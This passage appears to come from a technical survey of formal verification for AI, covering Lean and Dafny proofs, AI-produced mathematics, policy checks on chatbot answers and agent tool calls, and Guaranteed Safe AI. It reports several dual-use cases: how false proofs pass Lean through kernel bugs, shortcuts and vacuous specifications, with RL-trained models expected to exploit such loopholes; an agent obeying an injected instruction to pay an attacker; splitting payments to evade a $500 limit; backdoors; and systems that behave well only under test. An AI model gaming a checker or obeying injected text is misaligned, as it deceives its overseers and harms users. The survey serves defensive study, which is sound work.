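The conformal shield failed less often mainly because it usually blocked every action. With settings chosen to maximise safe runs, a simpler shield that treats the estimated error rates as exact did best, with 38% of runs safe. None of these figures would be acceptable for a real aircraft.

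The results depend heavily on how precisely perception identifies the true state. On the cart-pole task, each observation almost determines that state. Runs finished safely about 97% to 99% of the time with every shield except the interval shield, which could not run because it needed too much computation for a model with 82 states. Better perception may therefore help more than a more sophisticated shield.

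### When deployment differs from calibration

The statistical guarantees hold only if the deployment data resembles the calibration data. Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new image are equally likely to appear in any order. If a detector is calibrated in clear weather, images taken in fog violate this assumption.

Even when the condition holds, the standard conformal guarantee is an average over all images. If only 1% of images contain a hazard, prediction sets that are right 99% of the time could leave out the hazard every time one appears. Calibrating separately for each true state, as Scarbro and Mangal do, prevents this but requires enough examples of every hazard.

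Their method is also vulnerable to changes in the error rates themselves, which they call deployment shift. The intervals allow for small differences, but the error rates in fog may fall outside intervals estimated on clear days. Collecting more clear-weather images narrows the intervals, so the shield permits more actions without becoming any safer in fog.

Perception contracts help because they can state some of these conditions explicitly. If a contract excludes low sun, the aircraft can use a clock and its location, instead of the camera, to determine when not to taxi. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought to test. Testers may not have considered, for example, fresh markings painted beside the old centre line.

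## Machine-written proofs and programs that a small checker can test

Katz and colleagues had trouble stating what their proof about a camera covered because nobody has defined "looks like a runway". Symbolic checking has scaled in formal mathematics and software, where every term already has an exact definition. A large, untrusted neural model searches for a proof or program, and a small, trusted program checks the result.

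### What a proof kernel checks

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. Much recent AI work uses one called Lean. In Lean a proof is an expression, and a component called the kernel works out what that expression proves. This is a complete theorem:

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

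The part before := is the statement that, for any two propositions p and q, "q and p" follows from a proof h that both hold. The part after := is the proof. It joins the second half of h, which proves q, and the first half, which proves p, in that order. The kernel compares the result with the statement and accepts it. If a model wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the pair would prove "p and q", and Lean would reject it.

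People rarely write long proofs this way. They use tactics, which are small programs that search for the next steps, and Mathlib, a large library of proved theorems. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes this machinery as millions of lines of code and treats it as untrusted, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. In *The State of Lean* (2026), Lean's chief architect, de Moura, adds that people can export proofs and check them with other programs.

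Checking a proof usually takes much less computation than finding one. If a proof takes 30 steps and there are 100 possible moves at each step, there are 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible sequences to search, while the kernel checks only the 30 steps it receives. Because the kernel receives only the finished proof, its result is the same whether the proof came from a student, a very large neural network or a lucky guess, so nobody has to interpret the model to check its proof.

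A valid proof shows that the statement follows from Lean's logic, so whether the proof establishes truth also depends on that logic. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) explains why, for claims of the form "this program never does X", the logic only needs to be consistent. If such a claim is false, some run of the program does X, and the logic can prove this by replaying the run. If the logic also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent.

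### A short function and its proof

The same idea works for programs. Dafny is a language in which programmers write the specification next to the code. This function finds the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
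  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which the caller must guarantee. Here the list must not be empty, since an empty list has no largest number. The "ensures" lines are the postcondition, which the function must guarantee: no number in the list exceeds m, and m is in the list.

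The "invariant" lines must hold before every pass through the loop. They state that m is the largest of the first i numbers. For the list 3, 7, 5, m is 3 when i is 1, and 7 when i is 2 or 3. The proof has three parts:

1. At the start, i is 1 and m is the first number, so m is the largest of the first one.
2. If m is the largest of the first i numbers, one pass compares it with the next number and keeps the larger. Now m is the largest of the first i + 1.
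3. The loop ends when i equals the length of the list, and the invariant then gives the postcondition.

Dafny also checks that the loop ends, which it must, because i grows by 1 each time. The proof covers lists of every length.

Dafny turns the three parts into formulas and passes them to a solver. Verus does much the same for programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Users of either tool must trust the solver and the program that writes the formulas, which together are much larger than Lean's kernel.

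### Mathematics up to November 2026

According to a presentation by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold level with informal reasoning. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which still used Lean, solved five of the six problems in 2025 together with a geometry program, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025).

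Models can solve hard problems without formal proofs, but then people have to check the answers. OpenAI released prose solutions to ten research-level problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Formal proofs of research results followed within months. On 1 August, OpenAI published 249 pages with ten results, each with a Lean proof, on problems that had been open for at least a decade, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes. Anthropic then announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. The Lean proof has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Nobody will read them all, but the theorem fits on one line: if n is greater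 than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors and called the manuscripts raw research data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

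The first errors surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Another mathematician, Alex Townsend, thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That seems right, since a kernel can check hundreds of proofs, a task that would exhaust human referees.

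Outsiders also can't use formal proofs they don't have access to. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

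### Programs that come with proofs

Bursuc and colleagues call the equivalent for software "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. They collected 12,504 specifications (3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean) and tested nine models on those that passed their quality checks. One task is to write a program that adds two numbers represented as lists of bits. The result must be a valid list of bits whose value equals the sum of the two inputs.

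| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |
| Lean, tasks with weaker specifications | 4,006 | 38.0% (GPT-5) | 41.8% |

Most tasks allowed each model five attempts, so the last column can reflect 45 attempts at a task. The checker identifies which of the 45 answers is right. In most settings users wouldn't know, so the figure would overstate how useful the models are.

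The models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because Rust's numbers have a fixed size, so a proof must rule out overflow. On tasks that involve arithmetic on very large numbers, the models succeeded 48.4% of the time in Dafny and 4.8% in Verus. The researchers think models do worse in Lean because their Lean training was mostly on mathematics.

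These rates date from September 2025 and are probably too low for current models. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the model only adds the missing annotations to a finished program, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. Most solutions in the 2025 benchmark fit in 100 lines, but later work has moved towards real projects. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), for example, also uses Dalek Bench, where a model has to complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing codebase.

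*Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker of safety certificates, meant for Linux. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system (unrelated to Lean's kernel). A built-in verifier must first accept each program, and it can reject safe programs that are too complicated for it. Users could get more programs accepted by attaching a certificate of safety, but Linux would then need a reliable way to check the certificates. Proofs show that Keel's logic is sound, that it does not misuse memory, and that its running time grows at most linearly with the size of its input.

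Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the checker, the C code and the proofs under the researchers' direction. The researchers don't rely on either model for correctness, because Lean checks every proof. The researchers also found bugs in BCF, the checker that Keel is designed to replace. But a certificate checker is small by design, so Keel is weak evidence that models could verify a whole operating system.

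### Why the problems of learned logic don't arise

In Max, the language defines "less than" and "length", so no network has to decide whether 7 is less than 5, and no word in a proof about Max depends on training for its meaning. The car that read pedestrians as red lights, by contrast, had a valid rule with the wrong meaning attached to its words.

Grounding, which used up ∂ILP's memory, isn't needed either. The proof for Max doesn't list the possible inputs. Its second part covers "the first i numbers" for every i at once, and the work of checking the proof depends on its length.

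The program that passes the check can also be the program that people run, as with VIPER's decision tree, so there is no soft version to round off and no extracted approximation to compare with a network. Unlike the tree, the program can be written in any style and at any length, and it can even be unreadable as long as people can read the specification.

People learn nothing about the model from a checked proof. Even after a thousand correct proofs, the next one could be wrong, so it needs its own check. The same model might also write a misleading email or attack the computer on which it runs, and checking its proofs doesn't rule that out. The method covers only the artifacts that somebody checks and the requirements that the formal language can express, which leaves out most of what people ask models to do.

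### How false proofs get past Lean

The simplest way to get Lean to accept a false theorem is to assume it. Users can declare axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, or write the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list deserves attention.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large project that used AI to formalise a theorem from quantum complexity theory. Each time Lean built the project, an automatic audit listed the axioms behind the main theorems. One change to the project altered the audit's list of permitted axioms, and another check caught this fourteen minutes later. But the audit cannot detect an unproved assumption written as a condition of the theorem. A proof of "If P, then Q" may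 need no extra axioms even when nobody has proved P, so a person has to read the theorem's statement.

Shortcuts for speed can also let false proofs through. Some proofs involve so much calculation that the kernel would take too long, so Lean has a command, native_decide, that runs compiled code and accepts the answer. Trail of Bits found a case where the compiled code was wrong. For a one-byte piece of a text at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof could therefore show that the same text was both empty and not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, and Trail of Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof's list of axioms still showed that it used native_decide, because the command adds an entry to that list.

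*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports a related fault. Lean finds compiled code by name and does not check that it matches the current definitions. The researchers used a leftover file from an earlier version to get Lean to accept a proof of "false". They now record a digital fingerprint of each compiled file, and have produced a second version of their main proof in which the kernel does all the calculations.

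A program called Comparator closes several of these loopholes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved problems, uses it to check proofs that a model writes in an isolated container without network access. Comparator has its own copy of the statement and of every definition the statement uses. It accepts a proof only if the proof's statement and definitions are identical to those copies, it uses only permitted axioms, and the kernel successfully rechecks the whole proof from the beginning. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the container's isolation.

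In the summer of 2026, the kernel itself turned out to have bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that was accepted by both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it's even and replacing n by 3n + 1 when it's odd. Lean's kernel had failed to check part of a complicated kind of definition, and Comparator gave no protection. According to Lean's release notes (2026), nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar had exploited a different one in nanoda at the same time.

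The August release notes of Lean (2026) describe two more bugs that let people prove "false". In one, the result of the kernel's check for whether two expressions were equal could depend on its earlier comparisons. OpenAI's internal models helped find this bug, and an OpenAI agent then used it to build two different false proofs. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof that exploited the other bug.

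These false proofs were constructed deliberately, and someone writing a proof in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident. People can also recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. Models trained with a reward for each proof Lean accepts are a greater worry. More capable models are more likely to find the bugs in a faulty kernel, though a correct kernel gives the right verdict however capable the model is. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found that Lean had accepted at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 because of an earlier bug. They expect models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

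*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that Lean merely moves trust to the kernel, the compiler, the operating system and the layer that translates the model's tokens. The translation layer doesn't need to be trusted, because Lean checks the finished file, and a translation error would either make a valid proof fail or visibly change the text. The other three do require trust, but people can check the same proof with different kernels on different machines, and a false proof would have to pass every check.

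### Hardware and libraries below the proof

Kernels also depend on the software and hardware they run on. The August release fixed a counter that could overflow on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The overflow corrupted the memory and could lead to a proof of "false". Lean also stopped using old versions of an arithmetic library that gave wrong results in rare cases.

A verified program also depends on unproved assumptions when it runs. Keel connects its proofs to its C code using two axioms about functions outside the program and embedded machine instructions. If one of those functions does not behave as assumed, the computer may fail even though the theorem remains valid.

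*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that used AI to produce proofs for a system, from its application down to its chip designs, without human review of the proofs. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the first design files. In two later steps, a solver checks that one version of the circuit is equivalent to the next, because no general tool can import such designs into Lean. None of these checks can detect a flaw in a finished chip.

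### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The most common failures can occur without a bug. Without its second "ensures" line, Max would only have to return a number at least as large as everything in the list. A program that adds 1,000 to the maximum, returning 1,007 for the list 3, 7, 5, would then have a valid proof because the specification is too weak.

A specification can also be vacuous. If the precondition required the length to be both above and below zero, Dafny would accept any postcondition, because no list could meet the precondition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this kind of mistake in CombiBench, a set of formal combinatorics problems. One theorem's conditions contradicted each other, so a model could prove it without doing the mathematics.

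Lean's conventions cause subtler errors. In Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), 2 − 3 is 0, so the statement "a − b + b = a" is false for a = 2 and b = 3, where the left side is 3. Lean also defines 2/0 as 0. These conventions are harmless for people who know them, but they can silently change what a translated problem means.

Sometimes a problem is wrong before anyone translates it. One benchmark gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u is y − 2x, but the formula has x and u swapped. For n = 1 it gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40.

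Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their later versions, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they produced a proof of the defect, such as a counterexample. Many versions share the same problems and some warnings are false alarms, so these figures aren't error rates. Correcting the statements raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

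Bursuc and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often a valid proof about software fails to establish what the task was meant to require. They read five successful solutions from each combination of language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original, so about a quarter of the successes they inspected had this problem. The sample was small, and the problems were unevenly spread. Weak specifications were common in Verus, where automatic translation had often distorted the originals.

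A correct statement can come with a misleading explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the proof. Lean's acceptance therefore does not confirm the original argument.

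Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that some solutions break down in finite time, with both a paper and a Lean version. To control m derivatives of a certain function, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the two versions prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean's check of the formal proof doesn't extend to the paper's intermediate steps, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

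The paper is related to the Lean code much as extracted rules are related to a network. Readers study the paper, but the kernel checked the Lean code. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, referees still have to check the one that people can read.

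## Checking chatbot answers and agent actions against written policies

A program that uses logic to check a chatbot's answers has to translate every answer into logic. A chatbot that explains a company's leave policy may give thousands of answers a day in slightly different words, whereas people translate a theorem into Lean once and can then study the result for as long as they like. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, made a service for checking chatbot answers this way, called Automated Reasoning checks, generally available in August 2025. Other groups use similar methods to check the actions of agents, which are language models that act through software tools such as email or a payment system.

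### A leave policy with three variables

A customer uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into variables and rules. A variable here is a named quantity, such as a person's months of service, rather than a placeholder like X or Y. Each one has a type, such as "true or false" or "whole number", and a description in ordinary English. The variables are the vocabulary of the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses this example:

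```
isFullTime                 true or false
tenureMonths               whole number
eligibleForParentalLeave   true or false

if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave
```

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether she can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. A language model translates her question into the premises isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the answer into the claim eligibleForParentalLeave = true. An SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic, then looks for values that satisfy the rule and the premises but make the claim false. There are none, so the answer is valid. Other answers give other results:

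| Full-time employee with | Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months of service | You are eligible | Valid |
| 18 months of service | You are not eligible | Invalid: it contradicts the rule |
| 3 months of service | You are eligible | Satisfiable: the rule neither proves nor refutes it |
| 18 months of service | The leave is fully paid | No translation: there is no variable for pay |

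The third result may be surprising, but the rule only establishes who gets leave and doesn't rule out leave for anyone else. To make the answer invalid, the policy needs a second rule, that anyone eligible is full-time and has more than 12 months of service. Most people would assume the second rule when they read the first, but it has to be stated explicitly for a solver.

If the chatbot says "You are eligible, and the leave is fully paid", the service can report the first half as valid and list the second as untranslated. An application that looks only for the word "valid" would pass on an unchecked claim about pay. AWS warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might count as valid if the policy has no variable for fake notes. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only returns its findings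 without blocking anything, and the customer's application controls what happens next.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* gives an example where the solver does better than two language models. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says this is not enough. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and tax, the visit costs $35.75. Visitors can also pay part of the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar but reduce the discount to 25%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both assumed that the smaller discount made credits a bad deal and judged the chatbot's answer correct. The solver found that using $15 of credits lowers the total to $35.34, so the senior does have enough.

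### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The company repeated the figure in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The closest published measurement comes from An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, and it is not accuracy in the usual sense:

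```
soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)
```

This is unrelated to the soundness of extracted rules. An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, checking each three times. Two-thirds of the answers in the test set were correct. The rules were generated automatically, and nobody corrected them before the test.

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Share of correct answers approved | Soundness | Ordinary accuracy |
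|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations must agree | 10 | 14.9% | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| AWS, one translation | 27 | 28.0% | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Language model as judge, three votes must agree | 30 | 32.4% | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 118 | 86.3% | 93.0% | 83.8% |

A checker that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstaining. The service recognised only about one in seven correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with the advertised claim. Of its 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18.

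That last figure depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If the service's error rates stayed the same and half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, about one approval in nine would be wrong. If one answer in twenty were wrong, about one approval in 160 would be.

An and colleagues argue that the trade-off is justified because a false approval does more harm than a delay in regulated industries. An unapproved answer can go to a human, or back to the chatbot with the solver's explanation. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of this revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%, though the same service judged the revised answers. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that businesses may still have to hold many valid answers for human review.

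Independent tests are scarce. In tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025), a consultant describes a small, informal test with an invented insurer that covers damage by zombies and vampires. On one run, the service labeled as valid the statement that basic insurance doesn't cover 51 zombies. On another, it labeled the translation of essentially the same question ambiguous. The verdicts the consultant examined closely did follow from the rules.

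### How often translations go wrong

The solver's result is exact for the formulas it receives, but those formulas can be wrong. For example, the translator might turn "2 years" into tenureMonths = 2 instead of 24. In its documentation, AWS describes the validation as mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors.

Translating several times and comparing the results catches some of these errors. In the tests by An and colleagues, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. All three translations failed together on about one in 56 wrong answers. A single translation led to approval of 4.8% of the wrong answers, so three that failed independently at that rate would fail together on only about one in 9,000. One likely reason for the difference is that all three translations used the same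 unvetted rules. The language models may also misread a sentence in the same way.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested translation into logic on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. The two formulas should be equivalent if nothing went wrong, and a solver can check this in under a second. The share of rules that passed ranged from 44.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on traffic rules to 67.1% for GPT-5.2 on wildlife rules.

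Some of the rest are faithful translations, because an error in any of the three steps can make the formulas differ. One of the researchers judged 25 of the first translations without knowing which had passed. Eight of the 11 that failed were faithful to the law, as were 13 of the 14 that passed. The other four each had a detail wrong. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small and only one person judged it.

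When the formulas differed, Amrollahi and colleagues had a language model find the step that lost the meaning and redo it. This raised the pass rate to between 78.9% and 85.7% when the same model did every task. When GPT-5.2 translated and Claude looked for the errors, the pass rate reached 90.7% on traffic rules and 94.7% on wildlife rules.

A translation can pass this check and still be wrong. Suppose the leave policy excludes people who have handed in their notice, and the first translation drops this exception. The English version made from it won't mention notice either, so the second formula will also lack the exception. The solver will correctly report that the two formulas are equivalent, even though both are wrong.

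Amrollahi and colleagues also examined the 26 rules that no repair method could fix. For some, the vocabulary of nearly 200 predicates lacked a predicate that the rule needed, so each translation used a different substitute. Exceptions also caused problems, and the translations sometimes reversed their meaning.

Sometimes translations disagree because the original text is unclear. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates medical device requirements repeatedly and uses the disagreements to find hidden ambiguity. *FOL-Proof* (2026) allows for several readings of a sentence and accepts a formula if it is equivalent to at least one of them. That is a reasonable test of a translator, but a company still has to choose which reading is its policy.

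### Rules about payments and permissions

A tool call already has a fixed form, so nobody needs to translate it. An agent that pays invoices might call send_payment with a recipient and an amount. A policy engine can check these before any money moves, much as a shield checks an agent's next action. Here is a rule in Cedar, a policy language that AWS released as open source:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts",
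  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource
) when {
  resource.approvedSupplier && context.amount <= 500
};
```

Cedar denies every request that no rule permits. If the only rule allows payments to approved suppliers with a $500 limit, Cedar permits a $400 payment to an approved supplier but denies $600 to the same supplier or $400 to an unapproved recipient. It checks the amount that the bank will transfer and uses the company's records to determine whether the supplier is approved. A malicious email might persuade the agent to try to pay an attacker, but it can't change this check. Rules about recipients, amounts and permissions are easy to enforce because ordinary software already stores the facts they depend on.

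*LEANGUARD* (2026) tests such a check on customer-service tasks, with policies written in Lean. Without the check, the agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. In one example, an agent followed an instruction hidden in a tool's output and charged an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. With the check, the agents made no forbidden calls, which follows from the design because the same policy defines violations and blocks them. The more informative result is that the agents' task success didn't change significantly. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and giving it a hint raised the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48.

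An agent can get around the $500 limit by paying $400 twice, unless the engine keeps track of earlier payments. *Tether* (2026) describes policies that depend on earlier actions. One forbids uploading a file that the agent copied from a confidential list and hasn't rewritten since. The policy can express this rule precisely if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. If the agent has only a general command line, every action is a string of text, and the policy can only approximate the rule. A company that wants enforceable rules should therefore give its agents narrow tools.

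Researchers increasingly use language models to write the rules themselves. *NOMOS* (Yu, 2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls and verifies them before use. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions into Cedar policies. One ordinary program builds the vocabulary from the tool definitions, and another rejects policies with bad syntax, unknown terms or contradictions. The second program would catch a misspelt tool name, but not a limit of $5,000 where the company meant $500.

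A proof can leave similar gaps. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a specification from the policy, then writes a checker with a proof that the checker meets the specification. Nothing proves that the specification matches the policy. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies the policy code, but when the agent runs, a language model fills in the values that the code checks. If the model fills in the wrong recipient, the proof still holds and a payment may go to the wrong person.

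### Rules about deception and harm

The engine can read an email's address and the size of its attachment exactly, but a rule against deceiving customers depends on the text. "Your refund is on its way" is honest if somebody has sent the refund but deceptive if the agent knows nobody has. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives "sensitive" and "harmful" as examples of context-dependent predicates that formal policy languages cannot express.

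People can still write the rule if a neural network decides when the predicate holds:

```
forbid send_email when deceptive(text)
```

The network, or learned judge, is then a labelling function, and the rule is only as reliable as its labels. *SCOPE* (2026) compiles written policies into programs that call such judges as predicates on text. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports how well judges apply policies given to them at run time. Its own small model scored 88.2 out of 100, and the best model, which was much larger, scored 88.8.

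Even a better judge can block far more good actions than bad ones when violations are rare. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails, 20 of them deceptive, and a judge classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It blocks 19 deceptive emails and lets one through, but it also blocks 499 honest ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes the resulting tradeoff. In that paper, a model estimates the probability that an agent's next action should not run, and the system blocks the action if this probability exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer bad actions through but blocks more good ones.

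Companies can sometimes avoid the judge by restricting what the agent can do. For example, a company might let the agent announce a refund only through a tool that sends a standard message, and only when the payment system has a record of the refund. This prevents the agent from falsely announcing a refund, provided that it can't also write freely to the customer. It doesn't define deception, and each other kind of lie would need its own restriction.

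### The case for formal checks

Formal checks leave better records than a language model acting as judge. When AWS's service labels an answer valid or invalid, it also returns its translation and the rules that determined the result. An and colleagues say this is enough to confirm the result with a separate theorem prover. If the service mistranslates "2 years" as two months, an auditor can see the mistake in the translation. A language model can also give reasons for its verdict, but those reasons may not be what produced it.

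AWS also lets companies save numbered versions of a policy that nobody can change afterwards, so a company can establish which rules applied when a customer got a particular answer. Before a new version takes effect, a solver can look for a case that the old and new rules treat differently. A change to a judge's instructions has no comparable test, because nobody can check its effect on every possible input.

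Checking a tool call takes very little computing because the engine compares only a few stored values. Checking a chatbot's answer takes more, and An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds, mostly because of the repeated translations. Experts must also review the rules, but only once, because the same rules can be used for every answer.

The most persuasive argument for formalising a policy is that it exposes unclear and contradictory wording. When An and colleagues formalised an airline's refund policy, they found that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but it was unclear whether this included people who took the delayed flight. Elsewhere, the policy denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but granted them to passengers whom the airline had refused to board. The solver detected the conflict between these two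 rules. A chatbot without these checks might have answered both questions differently for different customers.

Several hours of human work on the airline's rules raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to none. The test included only 18 answers that should not have been approved, so the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 15%.

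These checks work only if reviewers understand the rules, and precise rules can be hard to understand. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that works out exactly which requests a policy allows and describes them in a simpler form. It rejects any simplification that differs too much from the exact result. In a user study, people reviewing changes to completely formal policies were 39% accurate on the hardest part of the task without the tool and 93% accurate with it.

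## Guaranteed Safe AI and its world models

A policy engine can check that an agent's payment stays under $500, but not whether the payment will leave the company unable to pay its staff, because that depends on what happens afterwards. Proving anything about the consequences of a system's actions requires a world model, which predicts those consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues built their 2024 proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, around such models. They want developers of powerful AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and to show this with numbers.

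### The formal definition

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has four parts:

```
policy          past observations and actions → probabilities of the next action
world model     state, action → a set of probability distributions
                                over the next state and observation
specification   policy, world model → a number from 0 to 1
verifier        policy, world model → a range for that number
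```

The policy is the AI system. The specification's number might be the probability that nobody gets hurt, and the system qualifies if the verifier's range for that number is acceptable, for example 0.999 to 1.

The world model returns a set of distributions because people can be uncertain in two ways. They may know that a valve sticks one time in a hundred, which is an ordinary probability, or they may know only that it sticks between never and one time in twenty. In the second case, the model includes every distribution in that range, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. The shield for the hot water tank fits this definition, with the range of possible flows as its world model and the program that solved the game as its verifier.

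A verifier may also run forever and report narrower and narrower ranges, such as 0.9 to 1 after a minute and 0.99 to 1 after a day. (The footnote that defines this has the condition the wrong way round, so that the ranges would widen.)

The formal definition accepts any world model, even one in which nothing ever goes wrong. Only Dalrymple and colleagues' informal definition requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. People have to establish by other means that a model meets this requirement, and most of the dispute about the proposal is over whether they can.

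### The argument that testing is not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues want testing to continue, but they don't think it can justify high confidence in a very capable system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

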